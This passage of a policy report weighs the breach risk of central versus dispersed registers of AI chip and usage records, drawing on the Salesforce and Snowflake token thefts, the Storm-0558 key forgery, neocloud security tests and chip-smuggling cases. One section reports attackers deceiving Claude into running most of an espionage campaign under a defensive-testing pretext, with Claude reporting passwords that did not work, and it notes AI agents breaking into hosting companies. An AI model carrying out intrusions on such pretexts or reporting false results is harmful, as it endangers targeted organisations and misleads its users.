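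According to CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*, Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might have lost data, and the thieves had used a program to automate the theft from each one. Salesforce said that the thefts affected a "small number of customers". Both could be true, since Salesforce has many customers. The 700 figure is more than four times the Snowflake figure but, like the early Snowflake count, it includes organisations that may have lost nothing.

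The security companies Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks, Zscaler, Proofpoint and Tenable all acknowledged that the thefts had affected them. They presumably defend their own networks far better than a typical chip distributor does, but that didn't protect data they had allowed a supplier's chatbot to read. In the model's terms, they had spent money on reducing p, the risk of a separate break-in, but the danger came from q.

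The stolen records also resemble compute records in some ways. Larsen and colleagues report that the thieves searched several kinds of Salesforce entry, including "accounts" and "opportunities". An account is usually a customer and an opportunity is a possible sale, so at a distributor of AI chips these entries could show who has bought hardware and who is trying to buy it. Support tickets, which made up much of the stolen data, might mention a faulty server and the building it is in. A plan to protect official compute registers would miss this information if it ignored ordinary sales software.

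Wealthsimple, a Canadian investment service, lost data closer to a KYC file. It said the information accessed included customers' government IDs, Social Insurance numbers and dates of birth, although it contained the incident within hours. Most victims' losses seem to have been less serious, mainly business contact details and customer support messages.

According to Larsen and colleagues, the thieves mainly wanted passwords and keys that would open other systems, including Snowflake workspaces. At the time, Mandiant had not seen anyone use the stolen keys for further break-ins. But holders that email one another and send one another support requests have connected risks even if they share no supplier, because one breach can supply the passwords for the next.

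The common supplier made the thefts easier to stop. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's tokens for Salesforce, which ended the thefts for every customer at once. But the thefts had begun 12 days earlier, and the companies had not yet found everything the intruders had taken. On 28 August, Google reported that the intruders had also stolen tokens for Drift's email connection and used them to read email in a very small number of accounts. It told Drift's customers to treat every token connected to the chatbot as potentially stolen.

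Something similar happened to Snowflake's customers in April 2026. Thieves stole tokens from Anodot, a supplier that analyses business data, and used them mostly against companies that had connected it to Snowflake, according to RH-ISAC's *Active Data Theft Campaign Targeting Snowflake Customers* (2026). TechRadar's *Third-party integration tool Anodot data breach hits Snowflake customers* reports more than a dozen affected companies, while the thieves claimed dozens. Snowflake was still phasing out password-only logins, the weakness behind the 2024 thefts, but the stolen tokens worked without a password.

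How dispersed a register is therefore also depends on which outside programs can read each part. If 40 of 50 equal holders have connected the same chatbot, one theft at its maker could expose 80 percent of the records. At a = 1.5, that does about 72 percent of the harm of losing them all. A regulator could fairly easily ask holders for a list of connected programs, and could forbid connections that give a program access to compute records without good reason.

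### Why thieves passed over small companies

A reseller with unusual software, no careless contractor and no connected chatbot would have escaped both campaigns, even if its own defences were terrible. Companies like this have been protected mainly because breaking into them wasn't worth an attacker's time.

Herley argues that most people who neglect their security escape harm because nobody seriously tries to attack them. When he wrote, there were about two billion internet users, who would have outnumbered even two million attackers by a thousand to one. Sending a fraudulent email to a million people costs criminals little more than sending it to a thousand, but researching one victim takes about as much effort the thousandth time as the first.

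Florêncio and Herley (2011) point out in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* that knowing the name of someone's dog might occasionally open a bank account, but finding out a million dogs' names would cost far more than the information is worth. They conclude that attackers who work at scale don't face a weakest-link defence, because they have to pay to find the weak links. The earlier model of copied records ignored that cost by assuming that the attacker already knew which five companies had the record and which was cheapest to breach.

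Good targets get harder to find as they get rarer. If one company in 10,000 is worth attacking and a criminal needs one attack in 20 to pay off, Herley calculates that the criminal needs a visible sign that is 500 times more common among worthwhile targets than among the rest. A sign that picks out a good target 90 percent of the time when one company in 100 is worth attacking is right only 0.09 percent of the time when one in 100,000 is.

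The difficulty of finding record holders does little to protect chip resellers, because they advertise AI servers on their websites. Stolen passwords also make the search much easier, since thieves can see from a list of them which companies they can already get into. The Snowflake thieves had such passwords and didn't need AI to find their victims.

Herley's other obstacle, the difficulty of turning stolen data into money, still worked fairly well at Snowflake. The ransoms came to more than $2.5 million, or about $15,000 for each compromised organisation and 2.5 cents for each person affected. That would probably have been a poor return for a criminal who had to plan a separate attack on each victim. The obstacle doesn't protect anyone from a foreign intelligence service because, as Herley notes, an attacker who isn't after money has often succeeded as soon as he has the file.

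### What happens when attacks get cheaper

AI could make small companies worth attacking even if attacks still cost money. Suppose an attack on a reseller has a 10 percent chance of success and its files would sell for $100,000, so an attempt earns $10,000 on average. If the attack costs $50,000, no sensible criminal would try it. If AI cuts the cost to $5,000, the attack becomes profitable, and the reseller's risk jumps even though its defences haven't changed. A central store with records worth millions would be worth attacking at either cost.

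The same could happen to unusual software. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues made this argument in 2025, and lucavauda summarises it in *Failure got cheap*, a post on a personal blog. An attacker's return is the profit from each victim multiplied by the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a flaw and writing a program to exploit it. If a stock-control program has 100 users worth $500 each, an attack that costs $200,000 to develop loses money, but one that costs $20,000 makes a profit. If attacks became that much cheaper to develop, having few users would no longer protect a program.

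Easier attacks threaten large stores too, however, so they don't necessarily make splitting a register the worse choice. In the earlier example of attackers who prefer large stores, the yearly risk was about 2 percent for the central store and 6 percent for each small holder. If both attract five times as many attempts, those risks rise to about 9.5 and 26 percent. With 50 holders and a = 1.5, splitting still does less expected harm, because the break-even risk rises to about 67 percent. But if everyone who wanted the central store was already attacking it, and only the small holders attract more attempts, the store's risk stays at 2 percent and the break-even risk at 14 percent. Splitting then does more expected harm, because each small holder's risk of 26 percent is above break-even.

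So the important question is whether AI increases attacks on small holders more than it increases attacks on large ones. The best-known real case offers only a little evidence on this. In mid-September 2025, the AI company Anthropic detected a campaign in which attackers used its Claude model to do most of the work of breaking into other organisations. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

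Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group tried to get into about 30 organisations and succeeded in a small number of cases. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. The attackers convinced Claude that it was running defensive tests for a security firm, and it then carried out 80 to 90 percent of the operation. People still chose the targets and made the main decisions. Claude also made mistakes, such as reporting passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as secret.

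If people did only 10 to 20 percent of the work, the same staff could in principle attack five to ten times as many organisations. That would be a big change for an intelligence service that is mainly short of skilled people. But it holds only if Claude's work was as good as theirs and took little time to check. The invented passwords are a reason to doubt both. Some outside security researchers were sceptical of the whole account, partly because Anthropic didn't publish technical traces that others could use to check it.

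Even if the account of this case is accurate, it doesn't show that AI has made small companies worth attacking. The group worked for a state, so Herley's profit condition never applied to it, and it mostly targeted large and important organisations. The share of the work that Claude did also doesn't show what the attacks cost. To find out whether a four-person reseller has lost its protection, one would need to compare the cost per successful break-in, including the cost of failed attempts, with what a criminal could earn from the files.

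By 2026, AI agents had broken into at least one AI hosting company, so it would be a mistake to assume they still have the limitations that Anthropic saw in 2025. The agents' ability is now much less uncertain than how often criminals will use it against small companies.

Attackers have also become faster, whatever the cause. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* says that the time between the announcement of a software flaw and its first use in attacks fell from weeks to days in the second half of 2025. Suppose a reseller installs updates once a month. Attacks that start 21 days after an announcement would arrive before the update about 30 percent of the time, while attacks that start after five days would do so about 83 percent of the time. A large cloud company that updates everything within three days would be safe in both cases, so faster attacks would hurt only the reseller.

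### Whether small holders get the defences too

Defenders can also use AI to find flaws before attackers do and to examine more warnings than their staff could read. The most hopeful argument comes from *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2026), a mathematical study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Lohn argues that mass attacks currently mostly repeat the same attempt, so defences that stop one attempt on a target will typically stop the rest. AI could make each attempt different, so that each has a new chance of succeeding. Lohn asks how much extra defence would make up for that.

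His answer is surprisingly little, because defences come in layers. If an attacker has to get through k layers and each fails with probability f, a single attempt succeeds with probability fᵏ. The chance that at least one of N independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − fᵏ)ᴺ

When each layer fails 10 percent of the time, adding one layer offsets a tenfold increase in attacks. Lohn reaches a similar result for attackers who learn from each failure. In one of his examples, 100,000 attackers face 15 layers, and each layer takes an average of 20 attempts to break. If the defender has a 5 percent chance of noticing each attempt, the chance that any attacker gets through is below 5 percent. Doubling either the number of layers or the chance of noticing an attempt reduces that chance to about 1 in 100 million.

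By this formula, a well-defended central store has a low risk of breach, but small holders have a higher risk because they have fewer layers of defense. Suppose each layer fails 10 percent of the time, and a reseller has three layers while an agency has six. With 100 attempts a year, the reseller has a 9.5 percent chance of a breach and the agency 0.01 percent. With 10,000 attempts, the agency's risk rises to about 1 percent, while the reseller is almost certain to be breached.

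The result also depends on the layers failing independently, much as the case for splitting records depends on the holders failing independently. A stolen access token can get a thief past the password, the second login factor and the staff's training at once. The Snowflake customers who relied on a password alone had hardly any layers to which the formula could apply.

Small companies may get many of their AI defences from the platforms they already use. The thieves in the Anodot case said they had also tried to take data from Salesforce, but that AI detection had blocked them. A claim from criminals deserves some caution, though they had no obvious reason to flatter Salesforce. This kind of detection can protect small customers as well as large ones, without the small customers having to hire anyone.

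It is uncertain how quickly such protection reaches small companies in general. Lohn's model doesn't address this, and one blocked theft isn't evidence about companies that keep their records elsewhere. A useful study would compare how many attempts small and large holders of similar records attract, and how many succeed, before and after AI became common among both attackers and defenders. It would also have to allow for break-ins that small holders never noticed.

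Without those figures, a regulator can't be sure whether small resellers would gain more from the extra layers of security on one well-defended platform than they would lose by sharing its flaws.

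## Cloud providers and chip resellers: how unequal their security is

If compute records stay with the companies that create them, Microsoft will hold some and a reseller with four employees will hold others. So far, this report has used illustrative figures for how much weaker the reseller's security is, and measured breach rates for such companies are hard to find. But a US government investigation of Microsoft and hands-on tests of smaller clouds give some idea of the gap, which doesn't depend only on company size.

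### A stolen key at Microsoft

In May 2023, Storm-0558, a hacking group associated with China, began breaking into US officials' email accounts. It reached the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, according to Industrial Cyber's *CSRB reports Microsoft Exchange breach by Storm-0558, urges security reforms*. One of them was Gina Raimondo, then the Commerce Secretary. Her department includes the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, so its inboxes are a likely place to find out who is buying AI chips.

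Storm-0558 used forged login tokens to get into email accounts without passwords. When someone logs in to Exchange Online, Microsoft's business email service, the service issues a token that identifies the account and signs it with a secret key. Other parts of the service then accept any token with a valid signature. The hackers had stolen a key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts, and because of a flaw in how Microsoft checked tokens, Exchange Online accepted tokens signed with that key for business accounts too.

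The Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel, reviewed this intrusion, according to CISA's *Cyber Safety Review Board Report on Summer 2023 Microsoft Online Exchange Incident*. Help Net Security's *A “cascade” of errors let Chinese hackers into US government inboxes* (2024) quotes its finding that the key and the flaw together gave access to "essentially any Exchange Online account". The Board also concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate, according to Schneier on Security's *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack* (2024).

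When the Board published its findings in April 2024, Microsoft still didn't know how the group had obtained the key, despite months of investigation. Duo reports that the operation may have started as early as 2021, when the group compromised a device. A small company would probably do worse than Microsoft, one of the world's richest companies, at finding out how it lost a key.

The key was about seven years old when the hackers used it. Shamir's advice to replace the pieces of a key regularly applies here. If Microsoft had retired the key after a year or two, and its software had refused retired keys, the stolen copy would have been useless.

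The key could open nearly every account, but the group is known to have used it against only 22 organisations. In the model, a shared weakness exposes everything at once, but a spy with that much access can take only the few files worth having, which attracts less attention and may do nearly as much harm.

Microsoft's customers, unlike Snowflake's, could not have prevented the thefts, because a strong password and a second login factor don't stop someone who can forge the token that the service issues after login. Cloud companies often describe security as a responsibility they share with their customers, so after a breach it helps to ask whether the provider or the customer failed.

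The security of compute records usually depends on the provider. An AI company can encrypt its own model and data, but no setting it chooses will protect the cloud company's billing ledger and KYC files, because those belong to the cloud company.

### Ratings and certificates for smaller clouds

Neoclouds, the newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips, can hold more sensitive records than their size suggests. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all rent chips from them. The earlier example with 45 badly defended small companies measured each company's share of the register by computing power, and poor security did little harm because each share was so small. A neocloud with only 1 percent of the world's chips, however, might have the billing records of one of the few companies a rival government most wants to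 know about.

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, publishes a rating of these companies called ClusterMAX. Nanos, Nishball and Shen (2025), who work for the firm, reviewed 84 providers for the second edition, *ClusterMAX™ 2.0*. A third edition has since replaced the rankings, according to SemiAnalysis' *How the ClusterMAX™ Rating System works*, but the second is still a useful survey of how these companies differed in late 2025.

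To earn a recommended rating, a provider needed a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate. For either, an outside auditor checks that the company has basic security procedures, such as rules about who may access what. Nanos and colleagues call this requirement "the absolute lowest bar". At least nine of the companies they reviewed had not met it or had published no evidence of meeting it. These weren't all tiny companies, since one of them, Whitefiber, had raised about $150 million when it went public that August.

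SemiAnalysis' *GPU Cloud Reviews* lists 37 providers in the recommended tiers and 22 as "underperforming". It lists another 26, nearly a third of the total, as "unavailable" because even its specialist reviewers couldn't get access to test them. The tiers also reflect price, speed and customer support, so a low rating doesn't prove that a company's security is bad.

Customers put some pressure on providers. According to the 2025 review, Hydra Host, a marketplace for rented chips, lost business from very large companies because it had no attestation. Blocks and Files' *CoreWeave tops new GPU cloud rankings from SemiAnalysis* reported that Salad Cloud was among the underperformers without basic security certificates in the first edition. By the second edition, it had a SOC 2 report. Publishing the names of companies without certificates may be one of the least expensive steps a regulator could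 take.

SemiAnalysis also sells research to companies that buy and rent chips. Patel, Chen and Nishball (2025) state in the first edition of *The GPU Cloud ClusterMAX™ Rating System* that client payments don't affect the ratings. The security findings are fairly easy to check in any case, because most concern whether a provider had installed a particular update.

### What one customer could see of another

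Between April and July 2026, the SemiAnalysis team tested 25 providers more thoroughly, using only flaws that others had already made public, some more than three years earlier.

At one provider, the testers' dashboard should have shown only their own four machines, but it also showed another customer's. They then found that the dashboard's access key gave access to every customer's measurements, including those of banks, telecoms companies, AI research institutions and the national intelligence agency of the country where they were testing.

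The data closely resembled a compute record. Nanos and colleagues could see how hard each customer's chips were working, what some projects were called and how many requests the customers' AI models were answering. They could also see the customers of companies that resold the provider's chips. Someone watching those figures for three months could estimate the size of a training run, much as Sastry and colleagues estimate it from a bill.

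Heim and colleagues point out that cloud companies collect usage data for marketing, service analysis and optimisation as well as for billing. A single provider can therefore have several copies of the same usage record, and the one that leaks may be in a system that nobody thinks of as holding records. A rule that required providers to encrypt their billing databases would not protect the copies stored elsewhere.

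The testers found similar problems at other providers. At one, they could list 532 machine names and connection points on a shared network, some belonging to other customers. Another was running software more than two years out of date, and the testers used two of their own accounts there to show that one customer could run programs on another's machines. The tests exposed customer information at several providers, but the report doesn't claim that criminals had already accessed it.

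The testers gave each provider 90 days to fix the problems, and all of them met the deadline. The provider whose flaws exposed the intelligence agency fixed them within a week. This suggests that many neoclouds had insecure systems more because they didn't know about the flaws than because they were unwilling to fix them. Regular outside tests would help them find such flaws.

Security is unequal partly because some providers learn about flaws before others. Nvidia runs a programme that tells selected cloud companies about flaws in its software before it announces them publicly, so they can install the update early. Other companies learn about the flaws at the same time as attackers. In their 2025 tests, the reviewers found more than a dozen providers that had not installed Nvidia's fix for a serious flaw that let a customer's program take control of a machine shared with other customers.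 Providers that had updated promptly were safe from it, even though they depended on the same supplier. Nvidia could let every company that holds compute records into the programme at little cost.

Large providers also pay outsiders to report security flaws, and Microsoft and Google offer six-figure rewards for the most serious ones. The SemiAnalysis team knew of only one neocloud, Together AI, that paid for such reports. The others at most published a contact address.

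Even so, a company's name is a poor guide to the security of any particular system. In one environment, Microsoft's Azure cloud passed all four software checks that the testers describe, while an unnamed lower-rated provider failed all four. But in another environment they tested, Azure's graphics driver was too old. The model gives each holder a single probability of a breach, but a large company has many systems with different probabilities, and the compute records might be in one of the less secure ones.

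The biggest AI companies generally limit their exposure by renting whole machines that they don't share with anyone and giving the provider only limited access. These measures protect their models and data much better than they protect the compute record, because the provider still knows who the customer is, how many machines it rented and for how long. That is most of what a rival would want from a usage record.

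In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and gained control of some of its systems.

### Companies that rent from other companies

Many small clouds don't own the chips they rent out. In the 2025 review, the testers rented a machine through a marketplace called Dstack Sky. Dstack rents machines from companies such as Vast.ai, another marketplace, which pays whoever owns the hardware. The machine appeared to be in Thailand, and the testers couldn't tell how many companies were involved or which was responsible for security.

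Splitting records between a marketplace and a hardware owner can help secrecy. The marketplace knows who the customer is and the owner knows how hard the chips are working, so a thief who breaks into one of them gets only part of the information. Stock-trading regulators took years to reach the same division, though nobody planned it here. An export officer also gets only part of the information unless each company in the chain can identify which of its customers corresponds to which machine.

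Several marketplaces accept cryptocurrency and may now know very little about their customers. A know-your-customer (KYC) rule would change this. If every company in the chain did its own check, they would accidentally create multiple copies of customer records, as happens in credit reporting. It would be safer for one company to do the check and give the others a reference number.

A company that collects identity papers may also be bad at protecting them. E2E Networks, an Indian provider, made the SemiAnalysis testers complete a demanding identity check before they could log in, then charged them more than $7,000 for a group of machines it never delivered. The complaint was about billing, not security, but the testers had to hand over their details before they could judge the company's competence. Bitdeer, a Singapore-based provider, had an identity check so strict that the testers never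 managed to rent anything. A provider's KYC files can therefore include people who never became customers, and providers should probably be required to delete these people's records quickly.

### From the chipmaker to the rack

An AI chip usually changes hands several times before anyone uses it. Nvidia designs the chip and sells it to a server maker such as Dell or Super Micro, which builds it into a server. The server may then go straight to a large cloud company, or it may pass through a distributor and a reseller first. Each company normally records its own part of the journey:

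| Company | What it normally records | What it may not know |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker | Who bought the chips and where it sent the invoice | The building where the chips end up |
| Server maker | Which chips are in each server, who bought it and where it went | Later resales |
| Distributor | Orders from resellers and deliveries to them | The final customer |
| Reseller | The final customer's name, address and stated purpose | Whether the customer is a front |
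| Data center operator | The server's location and power supply | Who rents the server from the cloud company |
| Cloud provider | The tenant's identity, payments and chip-hours | Who is behind a tenant that resells |

Invoices alone can be misleading about where chips are. In early 2025, a Singaporean official said that chips shipped to the country made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's revenue, although Nvidia billed more than a fifth of its sales to buyers there (Fortune, 2025). A map based on invoice addresses would therefore have shown more than 20 times as much hardware in Singapore as arrived. Nvidia had already explained that its Singapore figure reflects where customers book invoices, and that the products almost always ship elsewhere (Fortune, 2025).

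A thief who stole only those invoices would also be misled, and would need the shipping records to learn where the chips went. But Singapore's government had the same problem when it had to investigate whether Dell and Super Micro servers sent on to Malaysia contained chips that the US bars from China, as South China Morning Post's *Singapore scrutinises exports to Malaysia of China-banned Nvidia chips* (2025) reports. A shipping record that lists a "server" but not the chips inside it is of little use to an export officer.

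A longer supply chain can also raise the breach risk, because each middleman may keep another copy of the same record. Suppose a server passes from its maker to a distributor, a reseller and then a cloud company, and each has an independent 6 percent chance of a breach in a year. All four hold the server's serial number, so it has about a 22 percent chance of leaking that year. Only the reseller and the cloud company record the final owner, so the owner's identity has about a 12 percent chance of leaking. If the maker had sold directly to the cloud company, both chances would be about 12 percent.

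### Ingram Micro

Ingram Micro, a large distributor of computer products, was hit by ransomware on 3 July 2025. Ransomware locks a company's files until it pays, and the criminals often copy the files first so they can threaten to publish them. The company took some of its systems offline and didn't resume full operations until 9 July, according to SecurityWeek's *42,000 Impacted by Ingram Micro Ransomware Attack*. During an outage like this, a government that relied on distributors for answers might have to wait.

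The criminal group SafePay claimed to have taken 3.5 terabytes of data from Ingram Micro. In August, the company's chief executive confirmed to analysts that someone had copied "certain data" from its systems, according to CRN's *Ingram Micro*. The company later notified 42,521 people. TechInformed reports that the exposed information could include Social Security and passport numbers, depending on the person.

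The notices concern the records of employees and job applicants, so they don't show whether the thieves took sales or customer records. The chief executive had promised notices if the company found that personal information was affected, and US breach-notification laws typically cover only that kind of information. A list of which companies had bought AI servers would contain hardly any of it, so the distributor might have no duty under those laws to tell anyone if the list were stolen.

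If SafePay's claim is accurate, it took about 82 megabytes for each person notified. That is a lot for a job application, so it may also have taken other data. Scanned documents are large and criminals exaggerate, so the figure doesn't prove much. But the case does show how little the public learns about the rest of a theft when the law requires a company to report only part of it.

It apparently did not emerge whose information the thieves had taken until 26 December, nearly six months after the attack. A rule on compute records would therefore need to require holders to give notice as soon as they suspect a theft, before they know exactly what was taken.

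### Breaches that nobody hears about

Microsoft and Ingram Micro are both very large companies, while the neocloud examples come mostly from tests with the providers' names removed. We hear about breaches at large companies mainly because the companies are large, so these examples don't show that large companies are breached more often.

A breach becomes public only if somebody notices it, has a reason to report it and finds an audience. A large company has staff who watch its networks. If it is publicly traded, it must tell investors about serious incidents, and analysts can question its chief executive. In Microsoft's case, a government panel investigated and published a 34-page report on what had gone wrong. A private reseller with no security staff may not notice a theft. If it does, reporting the theft could lose it customers, and no outsiders are asking about it.

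Suppose there are 10 large companies and 500 small ones. Each large company has a 10 percent chance of a breach in a year, and 90 percent of its breaches become public. Each small company has a 20 percent chance, but only 1 percent of its breaches become public. Each group would then have about one publicly known breach a year. Based on those breaches alone, a small company would look 45 times safer than a large one, although it is twice as likely to be breached. About 99 breaches a year at small companies would remain unknown.

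These figures are invented, and different ones could make small companies safer than large ones. Known breaches are little help in telling which figures are closer to the truth, because the breaches would look much the same either way.

The neocloud tests avoid part of this problem because the testers looked for weaknesses instead of waiting for news. But they could test only companies that gave them access, and one provider, Neev Cloud, did not want its service tested. Others patched serious flaws only after hearing from the testers, so the results may make them look more secure than they were. The results may also make one provider look less secure than it was. It blamed a missing security setting on its rush to prepare the machines for the test, and its ordinary customers may have had better protection.

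Companies also have a reason to keep bad results quiet. Nanos and colleagues had earlier published a finding that they could see other customers' machines on one provider's network. The provider's marketing team twice asked them to remove or rephrase it because it might damage the brand. Its engineers had fixed the problem by then. Nanos and colleagues kept the finding but corrected a date.

A regulator could measure the security gap between large and small holders by testing randomly chosen companies, whether or not they volunteer, and counting the failures. This would be much more informative than a longer list of famous breaches. A sample of 60 small resellers would be enough to distinguish a failure rate of 10 percent from one of 40 percent.

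### When the holder is the adversary

All of this assumes that the holder wants to keep its records safe, but some companies that trade in AI chips may be working for the people the records are meant to catch.

Smugglers need companies that look like ordinary buyers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, found restricted chips had reached China through purchases by shell companies and research projects, and through shipments via Southeast Asian countries. US prosecutors have also accused people associated with Super Micro of helping to divert about $2.5 billion of servers to China, allegedly using false paperwork and empty server casings that stood in for the real machines at inspections.

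The most prominent current case is Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. It spent roughly $2 billion on Nvidia processors and allegedly made them available to Chinese companies or re-exported them to China, according to a New York Times investigation described in Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. C4ADS has linked Megaspeed to $4.6 billion of hardware purchases. Thairath reports that Bloomberg found the company had imported equipment worth many thousands of times its cash on hand. Megaspeed denies all the allegations and says its business is legitimate and lawful.

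The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. In May 2025, it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to the company, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*. That month, US agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed in person and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation, which was continuing in mid-November 2026. Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024* reports that the authorities had not disclosed any charges against Megaspeed by then.

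Singapore's police found insufficient evidence that Huang had committed offences over suspected false declarations about server purchases, but they warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role in the company. Singapore has barred her from returning. Police are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Separately, four men had charges pending in Singapore in July 2026 connected with the supply of Nvidia chips, The Straits Times reports.

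Nobody has proved that Megaspeed broke the law. But companies like it would hold some of the records, so a plan to disperse them has to allow for the possibility that such accusations are true.

Defences against break-ins don't help when a smuggler owns the company holding the records. Encryption and a second login factor keep strangers out, but this company has the key and its owner is the person logging in. The German court's requirement that two people approve any access fails if both work for the smuggler. Tamper-proof logs would record what happened, but they would help only if someone outside the company read them.

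In the model, a dishonest holder has a breach probability of 100 percent for everything it can see. This matters less if it can see only its own purchases, which it already knew about. Its honest customers are more exposed, because it could pass their details to a foreign government without anyone breaking in. If an export officer asked about a customer it wanted to protect, it could also warn that customer the same day.

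The danger grows quickly if holders can search one another's records. Suppose 200 companies contribute to a shared register that all of them can search, and each has a 1 percent chance of being a front. The chance that at least one front can read the whole register is then 87 percent. If each company could see only its own entries, and all contributed equally, fronts could read an average of 1 percent of the register. This difference is probably an even stronger reason than the OPM breach to give companies accounts that can only add entries.

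Dishonest holders also weaken secret sharing. In the earlier three-of-five scheme, where each holder had a 2 percent chance of a breach, the thief had about a 1 in 13,000 chance of collecting three pieces in a year. If one of the five holders is dishonest, the thief starts with one piece and needs only two of the other four, which raises the chance to about 1 in 430. A regulator could raise the threshold to allow for this, but it would have to guess how many holders were dishonest.

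A dishonest company can also falsify its records. This isn't a breach in the sense used here, but it affects how many copies of a record are worth having. If only the smuggler's own files show where a server went, nobody can check them against another source. Investigators asked Nvidia for its records on Megaspeed, and did not have to rely on what Megaspeed chose to show them.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said of Megaspeed that "we've studied all their deployments of our GPUs and counted every one", according to Tom's Hardware. It would be sensible to have somebody independent check the count. But even a perfect count would show only that the chips were in the building that day. Megaspeed would hold the record of who was renting them.

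Location records can also go out of date quickly. In April 2026, the landlord of Megaspeed's Malaysian data center ended its contract and gave 68.4 megawatts of capacity to another cloud provider. Any servers Megaspeed had there would have had to move.

Nvidia has reportedly removed half of the Asian companies on its list of approved buyers. It has also begun requiring Southeast Asian cloud companies to join its tracking service to become official partners. A shorter list leaves fewer holders, and probably fewer dishonest ones. But the removed companies may still have chips and customer files from earlier sales, and Nvidia now has less influence over how they protect them.

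A regulator could require both sides of every sale to report the server's serial number and a code for the buyer, and then look for reports that don't match. Two shell companies could file matching false reports, but they would also need a server maker or distributor to confirm where the hardware first went. If an honest reseller has a 6 percent chance of a breach and the regulator's copy has a 2 percent chance, the extra copy raises the risk to that sale's record to about 8 percent. The added risk seems worth accepting for a record that a dishonest reseller can't rewrite on its own.

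## Studies of breach size and centralised IT

Studies that count breaches across hundreds or thousands of organisations give some indication of how often small holders lose records compared with large ones, which famous breaches can't show. However, nearly all the losses these studies measure are of personal data.

### Central IT departments

Some US universities let one IT department decide for the whole institution, while others let each faculty choose and run its own systems. *IT Centralization, Security Outsourcing, and Cybersecurity Breaches* (Liu, Huang and Lucas, 2017) compared 505 institutions over four years and found that those with centralised IT decisions were less likely to suffer a breach. According to Maryland Smith Research's *How To Guard Against Cyber Attacks* (2020), the study's final version covers 504 institutions and has the same main result.

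Centralisation seemed to help most at universities with a wide mix of platforms, applications and suppliers. Public universities and those that do a lot of research also benefited more than others. The researchers think this is because a single faculty can rarely afford a security specialist but a central office can. The central office can also warn every faculty when it finds a weakness in one of them.

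The study can't prove that centralisation prevents breaches, because a well-run university might centralise its IT and also be careful about security for other reasons. A university may also spend heavily on security just after a breach, which would make the spending look like a cause of the breach. The study counts breaches, not the records lost in them, so centralised universities could have fewer breaches but lose more records in each.

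Security can be managed centrally without storing records centrally. A university's IT office can make every security decision and still keep payroll, medical and student records in separate databases with separate keys. Similarly, one body could set security rules for 50 cloud companies, test their systems and send them warnings while each company kept its own files. The university study supports an arrangement like that, but it is not evidence for putting the files in one database.

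However, central management can create a shared weakness if the central office has an account that can change every company's systems. Suppose that, in the model, central management cuts the breach probability at each of 50 equal holders from 6 to 2 percent. At a = 1.5, this is worthwhile only if the new account adds less than about 0.6 percentage points to q, the yearly chance of losing everything at once. An office that can inspect and warn but not log in would avoid most of this danger.

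The 2017 version also found fewer breaches at universities that outsourced their security, after adjusting for the fact that universities choose whether to outsource. That is encouraging for small resellers, which could buy expert help without giving up their records.

Mohsin, Farokhnia Hamedani and Iyer (2025), in *Data Breach Risk of IT Heterogeneity and IT Centrality in Multi-Branch Corporations*, similarly found that breach risk was lower at companies that concentrated their IT staff and higher at those with more varied applications. Both relationships were stronger at companies with more hardware. The study used a matched sample of 456 US corporations, which allows comparisons between companies but doesn't give the yearly chance of a breach at an ordinary one.

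This result concerns variety within a company, which gives the staff more to maintain. It doesn't contradict the idea that varied systems protect a dispersed register against a shared weakness, because that protection comes from differences between companies. Fifty resellers could each run a simple, uniform system that was different from the other 49.

Comparing centralised organisations with decentralised ones also leaves out the risk of moving between the two arrangements. Suppose a record has a 6 percent yearly risk at a reseller and would have a 2 percent risk in a central store. If the move takes a year and the reseller keeps its copy until the end, the record's risk that year is about 8 percent. The central store's lower risk then makes up for the extra 2 points within six months. But if disruption doubles both risks during the move, the record's risk that year is nearly 16 percent,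 and the lower risk afterwards takes more than two years to offset the increase.

### Why a few breaches dominate

Most data breaches are small, but a few very large ones account for nearly all the records lost. Suppose 19 breaches expose 1,000 records each and a twentieth exposes a million. The average is about 51,000, which is far from the size of any of the 20. Someone who studied a period without the largest breach would calculate an average of 1,000, about a fiftieth of the true figure.

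Limiting the largest loss can therefore reduce the total more than preventing many small breaches. If no holder in this example had more than 100,000 records, the total loss would fall by 88 percent, even though 19 of the breaches would stay the same size. Preventing ten of the small breaches would reduce the total by only 1 percent.

Statisticians call such distributions heavy-tailed. In *Hype and heavy tails*, Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016) examined 2,253 US breaches that became public between 2005 and September 2015 and found that the sizes fit a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the size follows a bell curve. The median malicious breach exposed 3,141 records. But their estimates imply an average of about 680,000, more than 200 times the median, and only about one malicious breach in 20 exceeds that average.

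The number of records exposed in a single year is an unreliable measure of breach risk. A security company reported a jump in exposed records between 2012 and 2013, which came to 282 percent after a correction. Edwards and colleagues simulated many years in which the underlying risk never changed, and a jump of that size still occurred in about 18 percent of pairs of consecutive years. A government that centralised its compute records would therefore learn very little from one good or bad year.

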